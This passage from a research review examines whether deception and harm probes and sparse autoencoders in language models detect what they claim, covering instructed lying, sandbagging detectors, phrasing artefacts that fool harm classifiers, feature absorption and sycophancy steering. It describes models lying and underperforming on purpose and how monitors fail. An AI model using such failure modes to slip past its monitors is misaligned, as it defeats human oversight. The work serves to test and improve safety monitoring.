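Jayabahu points out two larger limits of the comparison. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, 700 against roughly 350, and the experiment did not compare the probes using equal amounts of training data. More ally trials could not have distinguished the two labels, so the extra data are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the experiment does not show how much they contributed.

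The more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be finding a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes or has worked out. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. One gives the number of items in two queues and defines the bit by comparing them. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to lie to rivals, a probe for the inferred bit, fitted on both kinds of trial, stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, and the delay for the inferred bit is evidence that the probe was not simply finding a copy of the prompt.

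In a repeat of that test, the ally-fitted probe fell only to 0.374. The model also played much less reliably, lying on 55% of rival trials and answering 73% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to train a model to lie about an inferred bit failed. The extreme reversal therefore comes only from prompts that state the bit.

A probe's perfect score was also a poor guide to how well steering along its direction would control the model. Steering the trained Gemma model along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was larger than the typical activation. In the instructed version, the direction fitted on ally trials was less accurate than the one fitted on both kinds, but it had a larger effect at the layer tested.

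### Frozen and refitted probes

To test how a prompt or a round of training changes a model's representation of truth, a researcher can fit a new probe in each condition and compare the AUROCs. But a difference may come from the model's activations or from the new probe's weights, and we can't tell which from the AUROCs alone.

Jayabahu measured the size of this problem with 15 system prompts for the same Llama-3.1-8B model, each with differently worded instructions on how to treat rivals. For 14 of them, the study compared a probe refitted on that prompt's ally trials with a single probe fitted on the remaining prompt and then frozen. On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which suggests that some prompts invert the representation of truth. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

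The gap was widest on a prompt where the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so both would have passed the usual check on honest data. How often the model lied did not explain the spread. Two prompts that led it to lie at nearly the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%) had refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can fail on data where a refitted probe succeeds. When Jayabahu froze a direction fitted on stated bits and applied it to inferred bits, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Freezing tests whether one particular direction keeps its meaning across conditions, rather than whether the information can still be recovered, which requires refitting. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before attributing a difference to the model.

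### Wording

The coincidence built into Jayabahu's game can arise by accident in safety datasets. Researchers often take harmful examples from one collection and harmless examples from another, and the collections differ in vocabulary and phrasing as well as in harmfulness.

*The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent by removing the words that best predicted the label. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models. As in Jayabahu's game, a value this far below 0.5 means the probe's ranking reversed. Flipping the scores would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separated the two groups, but by a property that was now associated with the wrong label.

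The editing may have created that property. For example, if it removed many words from the malicious prompts but few from the harmless ones, the malicious prompts could end up vaguer than anything in the training data, and the probes might treat vague text as harmless. The drop is strong evidence that the probes depended on the deleted words, but weaker evidence about how they would score a naturally written malicious prompt that avoids those words.

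Instead of deletion, a second test in *The Illusion of Intent* uses malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes also showed weaknesses on these prompts. In a small pilot, training on such pairs made probes substantially more robust, which suggests that the training data were at least part of the problem.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, edited the content and phrasing of prompts in separate steps. They trained classifiers on the final-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and reached at least 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the prompts usually exceeded 95%. Classifiers trained on activations from the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94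 to 98%. The harmful and harmless prompts evidently differ in ways that a classifier can detect without understanding harm.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests. For AdvBench, one collection of harmful prompts, the classifiers flagged the following shares.

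| Model | Original harmful prompts | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Across all the collections and models, the classifiers flagged 63 to 92% of harmless requests that kept the phrasing of harmful ones. They also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

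Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words. The middle column of the table supports this well. The last column is more ambiguous, because a classifier that treats all unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would get the same result. There is some reason to suspect this, since the classifiers caught at most 43% of harmful prompts from collections not used in training, and in some cases almost none. Testing the probes on paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would distinguish the two explanations. The substitutions also left some odd sentences, because Wang and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words.

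When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5 to 100% of prompts correctly in each of four collections. The models could therefore distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, at least when asked to, but the classifiers had learned something else.

Some probes, however, learn more than word patterns. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict what capabilities a query requires, and tested them on 220 queries whose wording points to the wrong answer. The probes got the targeted property right for 79% of the queries, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short phrases or sentence embeddings. This difference is hard to explain by wording alone, but the capabilities a query requires are not a safety concept.

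### Style and authorship

Probes can also detect writing style instead of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on clean data had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on that kind of data, but their AUROCs fell sharply when the text was changed to one of eight other styles. Adding several styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on styles not in the training data to between 0.979 and 0.983.

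This repair shows that the probes failed because of their training texts. If the models did not represent deception in a way that survives a change of style, no choice of training texts could have made a linear probe work on new styles. Larger models had looked more fragile than smaller ones, but that difference also disappeared with varied training data.

Kumar also tested whether probes could be detecting the model's uncertainty about its next word instead of the lie, since a model might be less certain when it lies. The correlation between the two was at most 0.454, and removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. This rules out uncertainty as the main explanation for the probes' results in these datasets.

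A detector trained to find deceptive text can instead learn to recognise which model wrote it. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports this problem in detectors for sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test. The detectors used embeddings of the written text rather than a model's activations. The detector caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both kinds came from the same model. It could also tell apart two models that were both honest. An activation probe could likewise learn to recognise the writer if it is trained on one model's activations while that model processes other models' texts.

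### Do contrasting instructions capture intent?

Natarajan and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about what probes learn. They study the kind of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on contrasting instructions. Each training example begins with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the same factual statement, inserted as the model's reply. The probe learns to predict which instruction preceded the statement. The researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe's input might end at "The blue whale is the", before the words that make the statement true or false.

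Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and token choices. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. They argue that the probes capture intent, because changing the instructions changes the kind of deceptive intent, while changing the facts changes only the content of a statement.

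The percentages show that the choice of instructions affects performance, but they do not establish that the probes learned the intent to deceive. The choice would also matter if each probe had learned the wording of its instructions, or the fact of having been told to deceive. All of these coincide in the training data, because the intent to deceive is present exactly when the deceptive instruction is. Shares of variance also depend on how widely each factor varies. The sets of facts were all short factual statements, while the instructions covered many kinds of dishonesty and many ways of phrasing a request.

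Two other results support the claim better. First, the probes work to some extent on replies the model wrote itself in scenarios without the training instructions. Second, Natarajan and colleagues trained control probes on instructions about joking, role-play, asking for clarification and other non-deceptive behaviours. Across all the test replies, the control probes' scores correlated with one another and formed a group separate from those of the deception probes. Such a clean separation would be surprising if the deception probes detected only an unusual instruction.

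Jayabahu measured how closely an instruction label matches actual lying. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, the share of examples on which the two agree is

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If a model never lies when told to be honest and lies in 80% of cases when told to deceive, they agree on 90% of examples. If it always obeys, they agree on all of them, and no probe fitted to those data can distinguish being told to lie from lying.

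To separate the effect of the instruction from that of lying, Jayabahu looked at cases in which the model disobeyed a deceptive instruction. Only two test groups had enough obedient and disobedient replies to compare. Probes trained on instructions ranked lies above truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.607 in one group and 0.080 in the other. In a further test, the inserted replies did not state the bit, so there was no lie to detect, but probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. These results come from a small game and a few instructions, but they show that a probe can classify instructions very well without detecting lies.

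### One universal probe or several targeted ones

If deception takes several forms inside a model, one direction may not cover all of them. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception from a psychological classification, including bluffing, concealment, white lies and dishonesty under pressure. They compared the resulting probes with the standard honest-or-deceptive probe on ten datasets.

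| Test data (Gemma-2-9B) | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model must convince someone of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie about known facts when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

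The single probe that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721, which is 0.032 more than the standard probe. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the gain to 0.108. This larger gain is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers used the test labels to choose each winner, and the best of many noisy scores is high partly by luck.

They used two tests to check how much of the gain was luck. First, the probe that performed best on half of a dataset also performed best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. Second, they generated new test data for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe written for a type beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases, but was among the top three in only 8. So targeting helps, though a probe written for another type often does as well or better. Six targeted probes, including those for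 evasion, forgery and white lies, had such highly correlated scores that they probably share one underlying direction.

The 0.374 in the table is another reversal, meaning that honest replies tended to score as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a spokesperson for Boeing who is told to protect the company's reputation even if that requires leaving things out. Asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the crashes of its 737 MAX, the model answers truthfully. The standard probe flagged this reply as deceptive, and the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. This resembles the confusion between true and prescribed answers in Jayabahu's game, but Jayabahu does not claim that the same mechanism explains the 0.374, and no experiment has tested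 whether it does.

### Choosing which parts of the activation to use

A possible alternative to a narrower probe is to restrict which components of the activations the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, keeping the training data fixed. They trained on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested on three of the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: two on insider trading, called Report and Confirm, and one on sandbagging.

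The probe trained on role-playing had AUROCs of 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on sandbagging when it used the full activations. The researchers then kept the first 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. Probes trained on each test dataset within these components reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950. The components therefore contained the information needed to classify the test data, but the probe trained on role-playing had weighted the wrong directions.

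They then searched for a better subset of components, adding one at a time and keeping whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing data. With 8 to 15 components on average, this raised the AUROC to 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on sandbagging. These scores are an upper bound, since anyone who had labelled examples of the target behaviour could train on them directly.

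Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to choose the components without those labels. For each component, a language model compared the training texts that scored highest and lowest, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to carry over to other situations. A probe using the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on Report, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full activations, so a large weight did not indicate that a component represented deception in general.

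Yoo and Skapars used only one model and one training dataset, and they did not intervene on the components to see whether the model uses them. The method also depends on the language model's judgement of what a component represents, which may be mistaken in the same way as a researcher's label.

### Where the studies disagree

The largest gap is between results on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and those on smaller models. On sandbagging, the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in the 70-billion-parameter model, while the standard instruction probe had 0.518 in Gemma-2-9B and the role-playing probe had 0.606 in Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model may represent deception more uniformly, but the studies also differ in the layer they read and in how they combine tokens. Natarajan and colleagues repeated only their analysis of variance on the 70-billion-parameter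 model, so they did not test whether their targeted probes had an advantage there. Size alone probably does not guarantee a robust probe, since Kumar's larger models were more fragile than the smaller ones before the training data became more varied.

Kumar disagrees with Wang and colleagues about why probes fail. Wang and colleagues argue that probes inherently learn superficial patterns, since three types of classifier all failed on the harmless rewrites. But all three were trained on the same data, in which phrasing and harm coincided, so changing the classifier could not be expected to help. Kumar's probes improved when the training data separated phrasing from harm, as did those in the pilot in *The Illusion of Intent*. The evidence therefore suggests that the failures come mostly from the training data.

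The studies also seem to disagree about whether deception corresponds to a single direction. Kumar rejects that hypothesis because probes limited to one dimension reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. However, a linear probe combines all its dimensions into one weight vector, which is itself a single direction, and that direction separated the clean data almost perfectly. Kumar's result shows instead that the signal is spread over many weak components. This and the poor transfer the study found between kinds of deception make it less likely that one direction fits every dataset, which agrees with the results of Natarajan and colleagues.

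Varied training data protect a probe only from relying on the properties that someone thought to vary. Training on several styles helped Kumar's probes with new styles, but this does not show that it would help with a new kind of lie. Controlled tests are also limited to the properties that someone thought to vary. A probe that fails when only the phrasing changes depends on phrasing, but one that passes may still depend on length, topic or the identity of the writer.

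The most effective fix, training on both honest and deceptive situations, also requires labelled lies. Researchers can produce these by instructing or rewarding a model to deceive, but nobody has them for a model that has learned to deceive without being caught. Jayabahu's results don't show how to identify a truth probe in that case. A developer would have to assume that the artificial lies are similar enough to the natural ones, and the poor transfer between types of deception is a reason to doubt that assumption.

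## Measurements of sparse autoencoders: split and absorbed features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their directions without labels, so a dataset artefact cannot enter through the labels as it does with a probe. But SAE training is biased towards using few latents on each token, and an SAE can often use fewer latents by merging two concepts or breaking one up. A latent may then appear to represent one concept while missing many cases of it.

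### Why training rewards splitting and absorption

An SAE's encoder computes each latent's activity, zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ), and its decoder uses the directions dᵢ to rebuild h. The standard design adds a penalty on activity, λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), to the reconstruction error, where λ sets the penalty's weight. A later design, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k most active latents.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves for a simplified SAE that the standard penalty favours absorption when one concept implies another. Suppose the first entry of h represents "starts with S" and the second represents the word "short". The activation is (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for other words that start with S. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both exactly, and on "short" both latents have activity 1, for a total of 2. An SAE with the directions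 (1, 0) and (1, 1) also reconstructs both exactly, but its first latent is inactive on "short", so the total activity there is only 1. If 25% of tokens start with S, including the 5% that are "short", the average penalty is 0.30λ for the first SAE and 0.25λ for the second.

The second direction in this example is longer than the first, so absorption reduces the penalty by more than it would in many SAEs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, do the calculation with directions of length 1. The second latent then needs an activity of √2 ≈ 1.41 to reach (1, 1), and the average penalty is 0.27λ, which is still lower than it would be without absorption. TopK also encourages absorption, because absorbing a feature frees one of the k places for another latent.

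Splitting reduces total activity in a similar way. Suppose every mathematical text is about either algebra or geometry, and that mathematics, algebra and geometry have directions m, a and g of length 1, at right angles to one another. An algebra text has the activation m + a. Separate latents for mathematics and algebra represent it with a total activity of 2, while a single latent in the direction (m + a)/√2 represents it with about 1.41. A latent in the direction (m + g)/√2 does the same for geometry. The SAE then no longer needs a latent for mathematics in general.

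Some splitting may be unavoidable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a latent in a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. If examples of a concept lie at −1 and 1 on a line, with a counterexample at 0, no single latent can be active on both examples but not on the counterexample. Requiring two latents to be active together doesn't help. A monitor would need one latent for each side of the counterexample and would have to flag a text when either is active.

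Absorption can also be partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the narrow concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent's activation was 0.67 instead of 1. In another simulation, the general concept varied in strength. When both concepts were present, the general latent's activation was 0.22 at a strength of 1 and zero at a strength of 0.75. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the general concept at both strengths.

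### The "starts with S" latent in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs published by Google DeepMind. They studied first letters, for which the correct label is never in doubt. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of another word.

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though a linear probe classifies the word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly,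 so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Ablating latent 1085 on "short" affected the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent had absorbed information that the model uses for spelling.

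To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first train a supervised probe for each letter. They then fit a second probe to the SAE's latents, with a penalty that favours using few latents, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. If adding one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count the feature as split. One SAE had separate latents for capital and lower-case L. Such a split does little harm if the researcher finds both latents.

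Next they collect the words that the supervised probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the chosen latents, and estimate the effect of ablating each of the other latents. They count a word as a case of absorption if one latent clearly has the largest effect and its direction overlaps with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe correctly identifies. If the probe correctly identifies 500 S-words and 60 of them meet these conditions, the rate is 12%.

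Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE's first-letter latents matched the probe's average F1 score. Latents in sparser SAEs tended to miss more words, while those in less sparse SAEs tended to give more false positives, so changing the sparsity did not solve the problem.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed concept. It also requires a trustworthy probe, which is easy to get for first letters but much harder for deception, where the reference probe may itself have learned an artefact. We therefore can't use the rates for letters to estimate how much of a "deception" latent is missing.

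### Consequences for filtering, steering and ablation

The table uses the two-entry example to show how absorption affects each use of a latent. Its results are for the word "short", whose activation is (1, 1).

| Operation on "short" | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Read the "starts with S" latent | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate the "starts with S" latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Ablate the "short" latent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
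| Subtract the "starts with S" direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

A filter that reads only the "starts with S" latent misses every "short", which is a fifth of the S-words in this example. Grouping training data by latent would put those examples in the wrong group. Ablating the main latent changes nothing on "short", because the latent is already inactive there, and ablating the "short" latent removes both concepts. Steering with the main latent's direction still works, because absorption changed which words activate the latent, not its direction. Steering only when the latent is active would fail on "short".

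Splitting damages steering more. In the mathematics example, the algebra latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with m, so steering with it changes algebra as much as mathematics in general. Adding the algebra and geometry directions raises the similarity to 0.82, because the shared part adds up while the specific parts point in different directions.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, measured this problem for toxic language. They fed profane and derogatory words through SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, checked the latents' descriptions by hand, and selected three to eight relevant latents per layer. They then subtracted these latents' directions while the models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. An automatic toxicity detector scored the continuations.

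In Gemma, steering with the best single latent from an SAE with about 65,000 latents left toxicity 0.062 higher than steering with the best one from an SAE with about 16,000, averaged across two layers and several steering strengths. For comparison, ablating toxic latents lowered Gemma's toxicity by about 0.05 to 0.08 in total. Steering with the sum of the wider SAE's toxic directions reduced the gap to 0.01 without making the text less fluent.

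This result fits the splitting explanation, but summing the directions also makes the edit larger. Goyal and colleagues multiplied the sum by the average steering factor, and five perpendicular directions of equal length add up to a vector √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long as each one. Some of the improvement may come from stronger steering. Summing the narrower SAE's latents too, and comparing edits of equal length, would separate the two effects.

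At high strengths, steering with a single SAE latent reduced toxicity more than any of the five other methods tested, including fine-tuning and prompting. Gemma mostly stayed fluent, but GPT-2's text became almost entirely incoherent at the higher strengths. None of those five methods steered with a plain difference-in-means direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether an SAE was necessary.

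### Comparisons with simpler methods

The encoder computes the latents from h, so it cannot add information that h lacks. It could still help a probe by giving it a few meaningful latents to choose from instead of thousands of activation entries, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and compared them with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

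For each dataset, the study picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When data was plentiful and balanced, SAE probes were the best option on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered the average AUROC on test data. Including them also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer. Randomly corrupted labels make validation scores unreliable, so for that condition the study compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

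Logistic regression also generalised better than SAE probes to altered test data, such as text in another language, partly because the SAE probes included irrelevant latents. A probe for the phrase "living room" included a latent for objects and materials in scientific experiments, and using only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

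In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Linear probes can be unreliable too, since Wang and colleagues found that probes for harmful prompts can rely heavily on phrasing.

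Simple methods have also done well at steering. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, simple baselines, including prompting and difference-in-means directions, outperformed SAEs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on work at Anthropic on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

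### Random baselines and chance discoveries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

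On Gemma-2-2B, they compared fully trained SAEs with two partly random kinds. In one, the latents' directions stayed random (a frozen decoder). In the other, the rules for when latents activate stayed random, apart from a learned threshold (a frozen encoder). They trained the rest of each SAE as usual.

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
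| Accuracy of a probe on the best single latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Single-latent probing barely distinguished trained SAEs from partly random ones. The editing test separated them better. It swaps latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. Part of the random SAEs' success on this test may come from the mask it trains to choose which latents to swap.

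Korznikov and colleagues base their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs mainly on a third baseline. Its directions started at random and could move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE, and up to 0.78 on editing. A vector that has a similarity of 0.8 with a random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept direction at right angles to the starting point. This baseline can therefore learn a lot about concepts, so the fully frozen baselines are a better test of what random directions can do.

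Random latents can do well at probing because the researcher picks the best of tens of thousands. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 50 are related to a concept, and a researcher keeps every latent that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate. About 3,270 unrelated latents will pass by chance, so even if all 50 related ones pass, more than 98% of the selected latents will be false discoveries.

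Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each latent, the method creates an artificial copy that correlates with the other latents in the same way but is built without the labels. The researcher keeps a latent only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a margin chosen to limit the expected share of false discoveries. This guards against chance associations, but a latent that tracks a dataset artefact would still pass, because its association with the label is real. The method may also reject both of two split latents that carry nearly the same information, because neither adds much to the other.

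### Choosing latents by their effect

In response to the poor steering results, Arad and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs steer well if researchers choose latents by their effect on the model's output. Researchers usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, which shows what the encoder detects, but steering uses the decoder's direction. Guo and colleagues' results support this argument, since their gradient method reliably found the latents with the largest effects for small edits. Choosing latents by effect may improve steering even when a concept is absorbed, but it won't make a latent activate in the absorbed cases, so a filter would still miss them.

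In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) trace part of the gap in steering to a different kind of splitting. Ordinary latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a contrast such as male and female, while one difference-in-means direction covers both sides. Their SAE keeps the latents with the largest positive or negative activations, so one latent can represent the whole contrast. They report that it matched or exceeded difference in means across probing and steering tasks on four models.

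### Training methods that reduce splitting and absorption

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns narrow latents to more general parents and lets a narrow latent be active only when its parent is. For example, if the latent for "short" has the latent for "starts with S" as its parent, the parent must be active whenever the "short" latent is. On GPT-2 Small, this reduced splitting and absorption to well below the levels in a TopK SAE and about the same level as in Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that trains nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activations at several levels of detail.

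The rule does not guarantee that parent and child are related in meaning. A latent for times of day and weekdays was weakly active on political words, so a test based only on joint activity identified a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" as its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also check that both directions align with a probe for the child's concept, but some pairs in their trees fail this check. The method also leaves many latents permanently inactive, and they do not test steering in their main experiments.

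Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens. For each latent, it takes the square root of the summed squared activity, then adds the values for the latent and its nearest neighbour in direction. In a batch of 100 tokens with 5 occurrences of "short" and 20 other S-words, absorption lowers the ordinary penalty from 30λ to 27λ but raises this sum from √25 + √5 ≈ 7.2 to √20 + √10 ≈ 7.6. C²R also multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 0 for separate latents and 0.5 after absorption. The full penalty therefore rises from 0 to about 3.8.

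The similarity factor accounts for most of the difference in this example. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar directions without the activity term, reduced absorption nearly as much. The table gives their results for SAEs with 65,536 latents. The last two columns are intervention tests. One ablates latents to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier, and the other tests whether changing selected latents affects only the intended concept. Higher scores are better, except for absorption.

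| SAE | Absorption | Interpretability | Removing a correlation | Targeted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.268 | 0.876 | 0.048 | 0.0038 |
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.931 | 0.035 | 0.0045 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.930 | 0.086 | 0.0061 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.931 | 0.105 | 0.0226 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.931 | 0.117 | 0.0370 |

The last four SAEs have almost the same interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description. But their results on removing a correlation differ by more than a factor of three. Absorption is a much better guide to how well an SAE works for interventions. With one small exception, the SAEs with less absorption did better on both intervention tests. There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on the interpretability score, since observing activations and outputs is generally not enough to determine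 the effect of an intervention.

Five SAEs at one layer are too few to show that reducing absorption caused the improvement, particularly as the designs differ in other ways. C²R did not clearly improve on Batch TopK in the fact-editing test, although its absorption was about a third of Batch TopK's. The table can help a developer choose between SAEs, but it has no row for a difference-in-means direction, and choosing between an SAE and a simpler method requires a direct comparison on the intended intervention.

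## Steering and ablation experiments: does a better probe give a stronger effect?

A more accurate probe does not reliably give a stronger intervention. Behaviours that are poorly separated in a model's activations also tend to be hard to steer, so a low AUROC suggests that steering will be difficult. But for a single concept, the direction that best separates the examples is often a poor one to add to the activations, and steering has little effect on some concepts that probes detect almost perfectly.

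### A preregistered test on sycophancy

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tests this question directly for one form of sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil published their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data. They tested eight models from two families, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion.

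They asked each model 568 trivia questions, kept those it answered correctly, and pushed back in four ways, each with five wordings: simple doubt, an appeal to an expert, disappointment, and an appeal to what other people think. A language model graded the second answers, and its grades matched one researcher's on 81% of a sample of 200. The main outcome was the wrong reversal, a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

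To find a direction, they used only questions on which the model gave in to some kinds of pushback and held firm under others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in, then averaged these differences over questions. Without this comparison within questions, the direction might separate hard questions from easy ones.

They measured AUROC by leaving out one question at a time, refitting the direction on the rest and scoring the omitted question. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and clearly above the AUROC they got after shuffling the outcomes within each question. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the user had pushed back at all, which reached an AUROC of 1.000 in every model.

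They then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models and repeated the exchanges on questions they had not used to find it.

| Model | AUROC | Passed? | Wrong reversals before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | No | – | Not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | No | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | No | – | Not run |
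| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Yes | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | Yes | – | Not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | No | – | Not run |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | No | – | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Yes | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

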